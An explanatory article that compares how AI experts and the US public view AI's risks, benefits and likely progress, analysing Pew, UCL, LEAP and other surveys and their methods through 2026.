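# The gap between AI experts and the public on the risks and benefits of AI

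## What Pew found when it asked AI experts and the public the same questions

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) expect far more good to come of it than the general public does. The main American evidence comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization that put the same questions to both groups in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reported that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults.

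A gap of that size could mean that the public expects too little of AI. It could also mean that the two groups share most of their worries and disagree only about the benefits, or that the experts who answered have reasons of their own to be hopeful. To decide which explanation is right, we need to know whom Pew asked and what it asked them.

### How the two surveys worked

For the public half, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults between August 12 and 18, 2024. All of them belong to its American Trends Panel, a standing group of survey takers whom Pew now recruits by mailing invitations to randomly chosen home addresses. Pollsters call the panel probability-based because nearly every adult in the country had some chance of being invited.

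Inviting people at random does not guarantee a representative sample, since most people ignore the letter. Of the panel members Pew invited to this survey, 91% answered, but the response rate was 3% counting everyone who dropped out at any stage from the first letter onward. Pew deals with this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the known make-up of the population. If women are half of a population but only 40% of a sample, each woman's answer counts 1.25 times and each man's about 0.83 times. Pew weights for many traits at once, including age, education, race, party, religion and how often people use the internet. Weighting can correct an imbalance only if the pollster can measure it and has a reliable figure for the whole population.

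No census of AI experts exists, so Pew built its own list. It collected the names of people who had spoken at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 or published in their proceedings, and removed those who lived abroad. The conferences ranged from large research meetings such as NeurIPS to business events such as the AI Summit New York, and several dealt with ethics, fairness or government. Respondents also had to confirm that they lived in the United States and that their work or research related to AI. Pew's "experts" are therefore US-based conference authors and speakers, including both engineers who train models and scholars who write about AI policy.

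The list had 8,377 people, and Pew found email addresses for 7,933 of them. Pew sent the first few hundred invitations in mid-August and got very few replies. It paused until the academic year had begun, rewrote the invitation, tested a $25 gift card on a small batch and then offered it to everyone. By October 31 it had 1,013 completed surveys, a response rate of 12%.

The expert survey had a response rate of 12%, compared with 3% for the public survey. The more important difference is that Pew could correct only the public sample. For example, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of female experts, but Pew had no benchmark to tell it whether its mix of men and women was right. It therefore left the expert answers unweighted, and McClain and colleagues state that they represent only the experts who responded. Pew's margins of error (3.1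 points for the experts, 1.6 for the public) account for random sampling error, but not for the possibility that AI enthusiasts were more likely to reply.

Selective replies could have inflated the 39-point gap, perhaps by a good deal, but it is hard to see how they could have produced all of it. By a rough calculation, the whole expert list would be no more hopeful than the public only if about 12% of the experts who did not answer expected a positive effect, against 56% of those who did. Such a large difference between the two groups would be extraordinary. For the gap to be half as large, the share among those who did not answer would have to be about 34%.

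### The general questions

Pew asked three broad questions of everyone in both samples.

| Question and answer | AI experts (%) | US adults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's effect on the US over 20 years** | | |
| Positive | 56 | 17 |
| Equally positive and negative | 23 | 33 |
| Negative | 15 | 35 |
| Not sure | 6 | 16 |
| **Feelings about more AI in daily life** | | |
| More excited than concerned | 47 | 11 |
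| Equally excited and concerned | 38 | 38 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| **Effect on the respondent personally** | | |
| More likely to benefit | 76 | 24 |
| More likely to harm | 15 | 43 |
| Not sure | 9 | 33 |

On the first question, only about a third of adults expected a negative effect, and nearly half either expected equal amounts of good and bad or were unsure. Among the experts, 25% chose "very positive", compared with 4% of the public. Public uncertainty does not explain the gap, because it is about as wide when everyone who was unsure is excluded, with 60% of the remaining experts and 20% of the remaining adults giving a positive answer.

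The 17% is the share of Americans who think AI's good will outweigh the bad, not the share who see any benefit in it. Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 adults about risks and benefits separately in October 2025 (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They found that 49% thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, and only about a quarter thought it mostly or very beneficial. But another half chose "somewhat beneficial", so three in four adults expected at least some benefit.

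The same share of experts and the public (38%) said they were equally excited and concerned about AI. Among the rest, experts leaned toward excitement by about three to one, while the public leaned toward concern by more than four to one.

The widest gap of the three, 52 points, is over personal benefit. Pew offered no middle answer on that question, so people who might have said "a bit of both" had to pick a side or say they were unsure. A third of the public said they were unsure. The 52-point gap is therefore not directly comparable with the 39-point gap. Even so, most of the experts expected AI to be good for them, while most of the public did not.

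### Ten areas of life

Pew then asked how AI would affect ten areas over the same 20 years. The table gives the share in each group who expected a very or somewhat positive effect.

| Area | AI experts (%) | US adults (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84 | 44 | 40 |
| How people do their jobs | 73 | 23 | 50 |
| The economy | 69 | 21 | 48 |
| K-12 education | 61 | 24 | 37 |
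| Arts and entertainment | 48 | 20 | 28 |
| The environment | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| The criminal justice system | 32 | 18 | 14 |
| Personal relationships | 21 | 8 | 13 |
| The news people get | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Elections | 11 | 9 | 2 |

The figures for the environment, criminal justice and personal relationships are sums of two rounded percentages and may be off by a point. Pew asked half of each sample about five of the areas and the other half about the remaining five, so each expert figure is based on roughly 500 people. Differences of less than about five points could easily be due to chance, which includes the two-point difference on elections but probably not the eight-point difference on news.

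The public's answers vary much less from area to area than the experts' do. Outside medical care, the share expecting a positive effect ranges from 8% to 24% among adults and from 11% to 73% among experts. The gap is wide only where the experts are hopeful. The public may have one general attitude to AI that it applies to almost everything, or it may have considered each area and found little to like.

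At the bottom of the table the groups agree because both are gloomy. Half of the public expected AI to harm elections, and so did 61% of the experts. For news the figures were 51% and 56%. The environment is odder: 38% of experts expected harm there, against only 25% of adults. It would be tempting to report these as areas where the experts are the pessimists, but 30% of the public had no view on the environment and 23% had none on elections. Among people who did have a view, the shares expecting harm were within about four points of each other in all three areas. "Agreement" seems the better word. (The groups were also fairly close on regulation and on several specific worries, such as false information.)

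Medical care was the only area where the public was hopeful about AI, and even there the share of experts who were hopeful was 40 points higher. More recent surveys suggest that the public is more hopeful about AI in medical research than in treatment. In early 2026, 57% of adults expected AI to be good for medical research and discoveries, according to *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's report on a University of Pennsylvania survey. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that adults were split on whether AI would make patients' outcomes better or worse. They also found that 30% were comfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 60% were uncomfortable.

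### Has the gap grown since?

Pew has asked the public its question about excitement and concern six times. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by August 2023. It has hardly changed since, at 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. The latest figure, from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), was 52% in June 2026. The share who were more excited fell by half between 2021 and 2026, from 18% to 9%. Pew worded the question a little differently in 2021, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but the near-identical result in 2022 suggests that this made little difference.

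So on this measure, most of the shift toward concern happened before Pew surveyed the experts. Although the total stayed flat, opinion moved within some age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that the more-concerned share rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30, but fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Pew's headline question, about AI's effect on the country, is harder to follow over time because nobody seems to have repeated it word for word. Several surveys in 2026 came close. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) kept the 20-year horizon but asked about "society" instead of "the U.S." The two surveys in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) kept "the U.S." but used a 10-year horizon. The polling company YouGov asked about society without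 giving a horizon, first in *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) and then, with different answer options, in a March poll for the Economist (YouGov, 2026).

| Survey of the US public | Asked about | Horizon | Positive (%) | Negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, August 2024 | the U.S. | 20 years | 17 | 35 |
| YouGov, January 2026 | society | none | 26 | 49 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | society | 20 years | 16 | 40 |
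| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | the U.S. | 10 years | 17 | 42 |
| YouGov, March 2026 | society | none | 16 | 47 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | the U.S. | 10 years | 18 | 39 |

YouGov's two polls show why such tables shouldn't be read too literally. The positive share fell ten points in two months, but the middle option also changed. In January it was "neither positive nor negative", and 18% chose it. In March it was that the effects would be equally positive and negative, and 27% chose it. The change in options is a more likely cause of the drop than a sudden change in opinion. YouGov also uses an opt-in panel and adjusts the answers to resemble the population.

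Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, left out opt-in polls because they can mislead. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3% did. Roser compared five probability-based surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive answers in every one, but the positive share depended heavily on the question. It was 9% in Pew's June survey, where 37% chose the middle answer, and 34% in a Quinnipiac University poll on whether AI would do more good or more harm. This is a good reason to trust the 2024 comparison between experts and the public, who saw the same options, more than any comparison across pollsters.

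Apart from YouGov's January poll, the positive share in the table has stayed between 16% and 18%. The negative share was 35% in 2024 and is between 4 and 14 points higher in every 2026 survey. Each of these surveys differs from Pew's original in some way that could account for a few points, and the dip between the two Annenberg waves is within the margin of error. But they all show a more negative public than in 2024, and other pollsters who repeated their own questions also found that attitudes had worsened. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Gallup found that attitudes had been improving until 2026 and then became more negative. Some people who were undecided or in the middle in 2024 have probably moved to the negative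 side.

The clearest shift in a single area seems to be on the environment. In the summer of 2026, 48% of adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI would be bad for "environmental protection and sustainability", up from 25% who told Pew in 2024 that it would be bad for "the environment". The questions differed in wording and in how far ahead they asked about, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a 23-point difference. Opposition to new data centers (buildings that house the computers AI runs on) in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between two Annenberg waves only four months apart. The public was about as pessimistic about AI's effect on the news in 2026 as it had been in 2024.

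All of this concerns the public, and Pew does not appear to have surveyed the experts again. Its 2026 reports on AI cover only US adults. Any claim that the gap has widened since 2024 therefore compares new answers from the public with expert answers that are two years old, and the experts may have become more or less hopeful since then. Even that comparison gives little support to the claim on the headline question. If 56% of experts were still positive, the probability-based surveys of 2026 would put the gap at 38 to 40 points, compared with 39 in 2024.

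## Do the groups disagree about risks or only about benefits?

In the ten areas of life Pew asked about, experts and the public were far apart where experts were hopeful but close together where experts were gloomy. This fits the view that the two groups disagree about AI's benefits but share most worries about it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. The University College London team had expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's. They found a large disagreement about benefits but "surprising convergence" on risks.

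Other surveys support a weaker version of this claim. Experts and the public rank AI's dangers in much the same order, but the public usually thinks they are greater. The two groups also tend to disagree less about risks than about benefits.

### The case for shared worries

The UCL team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a website where researchers share work before formal review. Its "experts" therefore include scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool. The team analyzed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those emailed, collected in June and July 2024. A quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States and 11% in Britain. To compare their views with the public's, the team reused questions that the UK's Office for National Statistics had asked the British public in 2023.

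Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. The groups were further apart on whether AI could benefit people's lives at all. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought it could not, compared with 36% of the public. But when people picked harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Next, the public chose worse customer service, while the researchers chose reduced social interaction.

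This compares a worldwide sample from 2024 with a British one from 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between the answers of researchers based in Britain and those of other researchers, which reduces the concern about comparing different countries but not different years.

I think the bigger problem is that the questions don't show whether the groups disagree about risks. Two people can rank the same three harms highest even if one of them thinks all three are far more likely. The 9% and 28% don't settle the matter either, because they reflect how people weigh risks against benefits. Someone who expects few benefits will say the risks outweigh them, even if that person sees the same risks as the researchers.

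Pew's survey is more useful here because it measured how worried people were. The table gives the share of its experts (US-based conference authors and speakers) and of US adults who were extremely or very concerned about each problem.

| Worry | AI experts (%) | US adults (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 25 | 56 | 31 |
| Less connection between people | 37 | 57 | 20 |
| AI impersonating people | 65 | 78 | 13 |
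| Misuse of personal information | 59 | 70 | 11 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 52 | 58 | 6 |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| People getting inaccurate information | 70 | 66 | −4 |

Rounding may again put some figures off by a point. At least half of both groups were highly concerned about five of the seven problems, but the public was more worried about most of them, by 11 points on average. By comparison, experts were more likely than the public to expect a positive effect, by an average of 26 points across Pew's ten areas of life. This comparison is rough because the two sets of questions used different answer scales, and a list of problems with more items like job loss would have produced a wider gap in concern.

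The public's worry is also more intense. McClain and colleagues found that 49% of adults were "extremely" concerned about impersonation, compared with 30% of experts, and 28% were extremely concerned about job loss, compared with 7% of experts. The exception was inaccurate information, which extremely concerned 34% of adults and 35% of experts.

Many AI scientists see both large benefits and large risks in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, which compared 2,352 AI scientists, all corresponding authors on journal articles, with a public sample. Bao and colleagues grouped respondents by the pattern of their answers. They classed 40.9% of the scientists as "ambivalent", meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the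 scientists were simply positive and 9.5% were skeptical, compared with 4.4% and 25.3% of the public. Most experts tell Pew that AI will be good for the country, but many of them probably expect serious harm as well.

### Evidence that the public sees more risk

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, measured risk and benefit separately and found a gap between experts and the public on both. They wrote 71 short scenarios of what AI might do within ten years, such as creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. They then asked 1,100 German adults and 119 academics, most of them also in Germany, to rate 15 scenarios each. They recruited the academics, who served as the expert group, through their own contacts and through addresses in journals and conference papers. About half of the academics described their own knowledge of AI as basic or well-informed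 rather than expert.

On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average rating for risk was 19 and the public's was 35. For benefit, the experts' average was 15 and the public's was −5. So the experts rated risk about 16 points lower than the public did and benefit about 20 points higher.

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much the two ratings counted toward a person's overall verdict on AI, from negative to positive. On the same scale, their results were:

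- Experts: verdict = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: verdict = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

The experts' verdict is more positive than the public's mainly because they see more benefit in the scenarios. The difference in how the groups weigh benefit and risk explains very little of the gap. Benefit counts about three times as much as risk for the experts (0.623 against 0.195) and about twice as much for the public. Yet if we put the public's average ratings into the experts' formula, the verdict is still about −20, the same as the public's actual verdict, compared with −4 for the experts. Whichever group's weights we use, the gap in perceived benefit contributes at least two and a half times as much as the gap in perceived risk.

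Brauner and colleagues found that the groups clearly disagree about risk, but their data suggest that disagreement about benefit divides the groups more. However, the risk ratings concern risk "for you personally". The team also asked about risk to society but dropped that question because the answers closely tracked the personal ones.

Evidence from the United States is harder to reconcile with the UCL view. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 experts and 400 registered voters about 18 risks, including loss of privacy, economic instability and the collapse of civilization. The experts were authors from three leading machine-learning conferences. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and in the team's statistical model the difference was about twice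 as large for damage as for likelihood.

Even so, the two groups ranked the risks similarly. Both thought existential risks (human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future) were much less likely than economic or ethical problems, but much more damaging. The main differences were that voters were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, and saw existential risks as more likely than the experts did.

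I would put limited weight on the size of these differences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers and offered each a $50 gift card, but only 120 (1.5%) took part. They also didn't ask about benefits, so we can't use their results to judge whether the two groups differ more on risks or on benefits. They point out that the data don't show whether the experts are complacent or the voters alarmist.

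### How likely is a catastrophe?

Pew asked both groups how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. Among experts, 20% thought this extremely or very likely, compared with 35% of adults. The gap was larger among those who thought it not too likely or not at all likely, at 46% of experts and 18% of adults. Pew didn't define "major harm", so some people may have had extinction in mind and others a wave of fatal accidents.

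YouGov has asked the public several times how concerned they are about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. That November, the share was 43% of 1,989 adults. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% of 1,112 adult citizens that June (YouGov, 2025). In the latest poll, from March 31 to April 2, 2026, 45% of 1,099 adult citizens were concerned, including 18% who were very concerned (YouGov, 2026). Apart from the dip in early 2025, concern about extinction has changed little, even though the public has become more negative about AI in general.

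Asking whether people are "concerned" about extinction is an awkward way to find out how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might reasonably be very concerned, because the outcome would be so bad. Someone else might think extinction quite likely but many centuries away, and not be concerned at all. People may also be willing to express concern about almost any way humanity could end. In 2023, YouGov found at least four other possible causes of extinction that worried more people than AI did.

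A question about likelihood gives a lower figure. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, so most of the voters who thought extinction was likely still ranked other issues higher.

The same distinction matters for a quotable result from the UCL survey, that only 3% of AI researchers name existential risk as their top worry. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 researchers answered in their own words. The most common topic, malicious use, appeared in 10.6% of answers, while existential risk appeared in 3.4%. The team counted "alignment and control" (keeping AI in line with human values and under human control) separately, and it appeared in another 4.0%.

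These figures measure priority, and a low priority is compatible with a high probability. Bias is a good example. Only 4.5% of the UCL researchers named it as their main worry, yet 55% of Pew's experts were highly concerned about it. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction might still write "misinformation", because it is happening now. O’Donovan and colleagues take the 3% as a sign that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. That seems too strong, since 51% of the same researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable. (The term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but the team left it undefined.)

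Researchers look much more worried when asked whether they should be worried. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, work experience or publications in machine learning, and 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". About 9% of the respondents worked on AI safety, but excluding them would lower the figure by only about two points. The sample may still be unusual, since only 10% of the people Field emailed replied. 43% of respondents also agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so some must have agreed with both statements, perhaps because they think the risks deserve attention but other people exaggerate them.

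The most recent probabilities from a large group of researchers date from 2023, when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in major AI conferences and journals. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of the researchers put at least a 10% chance on outcomes as bad as extinction. This is probably a range because Grace and colleagues used several versions of the question.

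The UCL team objects that an organization focused on existential risk ran this survey, and that asking for a probability hides how unsure researchers are. Those are fair reasons for caution, but a median of 5% still shows that researchers aren't indifferent to the risk. There doesn't seem to be a later edition, so it is hard to know how the same researchers would answer after three years of rapid progress.

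The choice of experts and the definition of a catastrophe can change the answer greatly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 people who work on AI's harms over several rounds, in which the experts could read one another's reasoning and revise their estimates. For 18 of 24 types of risk, they gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if companies and governments add no new safeguards. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is a much lower threshold than extinction.

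These probabilities have no good counterpart among the public. The best evidence on how the groups differ comes from the three surveys that asked both the same questions. In all three, the public thought the harms more likely than the experts did. Pew asked adults about major harm, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked voters about existential risks, and the German survey asked the public about AI destroying humanity or escaping human control. The groups therefore disagree about the risk of catastrophe, although many experts take it seriously.

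### Regulation

The groups are closest on regulation. When Pew asked whether they were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 56% of experts and 58% of adults said not far enough. More experts than adults said too far (28% against 21%), and most of the rest were unsure.

Majorities of both groups also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (53% of experts and 62% of the public) and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly (55% and 59%). Among experts, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in private business.

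This agreement is limited, because people who want more regulation than the government is likely to provide may still want very little. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked who should manage the risks of advanced AI, more than half of both experts and voters chose international treaties and organizations. But voters were much more likely than experts to want to slow AI development, while experts were more likely to want to maintain its pace or accelerate it.

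More detailed polling on regulation covers only the public. In its spring 2026 poll, YouGov found that 75% of adult citizens wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports which rules voters preferred in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group. The institute wrote the questions itself and surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the choice was between the ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. Most voters therefore seem to want AI companies to continue their work, but under binding rules.

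The exact percentages are less reliable because of how the questions were worded. For the 78% figure, the institute described the standards as preventing the use of AI to create bioweapons or to evade human control, while the alternative placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Few people would choose the second option after reading the first. The institute also reports that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. That statement combines two claims, and survey respondents tend to agree with a statement when they aren't shown an opposing one. The 86% who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch answered a question in the same format.

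The AI Policy Institute's own results show how much the alternative offered can affect support for a policy. Support for a ban on local data centers was 57% when the other option was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the other option included safety guardrails. The institute also tried eight framings of federal oversight and published the full wording. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. It cites a 2023 check in which YouGov asked a different panel some of the same questions and got similar results. But YouGov used identical wording, so the check tests the effect of the panel, not whether the questions were leading. The finding that most of the public wants more regulation doesn't depend on the institute's wording, since Pew and YouGov found the same with much plainer questions.

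## Who expects faster progress and larger effects on work?

The public may be less hopeful than experts about AI because it underestimates what the technology will be able to do. People who work on AI see new systems early and follow the research closely. Someone who mostly knows AI as a chatbot that makes mistakes could reasonably expect less of it. If that explains the gap, the experts' hopes are better informed, and the public should become more hopeful as the benefits arrive.

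This reading is right only if the public expects less progress than experts do, the public's forecasts turn out to be less accurate, and faster progress brings the benefits experts hope for. Pew's questions can't settle this, because even in 20 years people could disagree about whether AI had "a positive effect". Forecasts with dates and numbers are more useful.

### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, collects forecasts about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). About once a month, it puts five or six questions to experts, members of the US public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments). Each forecast is for a specific date, and the institute states in advance how it will decide the answer. For example, it asks in what percentage of US work hours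 people will use generative AI by 2030, and specifies the kind of survey that will supply the figure.

For quantities like this, participants give a median, the value they think the true figure is equally likely to fall above or below. The institute pays participants and rewards accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to report what they really expect.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute looked for prominent people whom policymakers might consult, whereas Pew surveyed conference authors and speakers. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

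LEAP's public sample is unusual because most of its members had volunteered for the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier studies and had been especially engaged in them. Murphy and colleagues weighted their answers to match the US population on traits such as age, education and party, but this doesn't correct for their unusual interest in surveys. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42% of LEAP's public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% in Pew's survey. The figures for experts were almost the same in both (57.5% and 56%). Different answer options may explain some of the difference in the public figures, but LEAP probably understates the gap between typical adults and experts.

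### How much slower are the public's forecasts?

Murphy and colleagues compared experts and the public on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. The public forecast less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. The other 9% showed no statistically clear difference. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, many of which covered several dates, so they are not independent.

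| Forecast | Experts (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **By 2030** | | |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 75 | 50 |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles | 20 | 12 |
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 18 | 10 |
| **By 2040** | | |
| US adults who use an AI companion every day | 30 | 20 |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs | 25 | 15 |
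| Chance that AI matters at least as much as electricity or cars | 63 | 43 |

The last row gives averages and the others give medians. The public's numbers are lower, but the public still expects substantial progress. Self-driving vehicles provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024, so even the public's forecast of 12% would be more than a fortyfold increase.

Individual forecasts also overlap a great deal. If we pick one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert will have forecast more progress about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. On some questions, such as AI's share of US electricity use, the two groups gave similar forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the largest data centers to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024,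 while the public expected 83.

The experts' median forecast in LEAP was that 18% of work hours would be AI-assisted in 2030, a little under twice the public's forecast of 10%. The highlights of the public opinion chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) mistakenly give the experts' forecast as 80%, eight times the public's, although the chapter's main text gives the correct 18%.

The gap between experts and the public has since widened slightly. In its first survey in 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

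The superforecasters' answers are some of the best evidence that the public expects too little. The institute selected them for their accuracy, not for any connection to AI. Murphy and colleagues found no clear difference between the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts in 69% of cases. Where the two groups did differ, the superforecasters usually expected less progress.

### The question about "rapid" progress

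One LEAP question appeared to show the public expecting faster progress than the experts. It described three scenarios for 2030, including a "slow" one in which AI is a useful assistant and a "rapid" one in which it outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, compared with 26% for the average member of the public.

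But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. The blogger titotal explains the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance might expect 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The share they should expect is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, which is higher than the 20% probability.

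The institute corrected the wording of its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The institute had a sensible reason for asking the question this way, since it can count panelists' votes in 2030 but can't objectively score an opinion about whether progress was rapid. But some participants probably answered the simpler question of how likely rapid progress is, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. We can therefore learn very little from the three-point difference between experts and the public. As titotal acknowledges, the problem affects only this question and doesn't undermine the rest of LEAP.

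### Checking the forecasts against events

In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and only one had been solved at the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median probability was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

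On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The solution came with a computer-checked proof.

Whether this counts depends on LEAP's resolution rules. The question resolves to "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Clay Institute recognizes a solution only after it has appeared in a suitable publication, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. If LEAP waits for that process, the answer can't be "yes" before September 2028. The 2027 forecast would then resolve to "no" even though AI had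 solved the problem, while the 2030 forecast would probably resolve to "yes".

We can score these forecasts with the Brier score, the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome. If *p* is the probability someone gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is (*p* − *o*)². A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

| Deadline | Experts' median (%) | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" |
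|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Stanford HAI reports that the public gave a higher probability for 2030 than the experts did. The difference was probably modest, because the Forecasting Research Institute describes the groups' predictions as much the same. A public median of 25%, for instance, would score 0.56 if the outcome were "yes", slightly better than the experts' 0.64 (lower is better). The superforecasters' median of 20.5% would score about as badly as the experts'.

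This counts against the claim that the public always expects too little, but it can't show that the public forecasts better. When an event happens, whoever gave it the higher probability gets the better score, whatever their reasons. Someone who knew nothing about mathematics and answered 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the median of every group. The experts also disagreed among themselves far more than the two medians could have differed. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

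Some evidence suggests that the public's higher number came from weaker forecasting. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from earlier studies for part of the public sample, and the less accurate people tended to give higher odds on the Millennium question, though the relationship was weak. Across all the questions, more accurate members of the public didn't consistently expect either more or less progress, so carelessness probably doesn't explain why the public's forecasts are usually lower.

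FrontierMath results give more support to the view that the public expects too little progress. The best score rose from 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, about two points a month. At that pace, it would pass the public's 2030 forecast of 50% in the summer of 2026 and the experts' forecast of 75% in the summer of 2027. AI has now solved a problem far harder than those in FrontierMath, which typically take mathematicians hours or days, so the best systems have very likely passed 50% already. The experts' forecast also looks too low, but the public's was further off.

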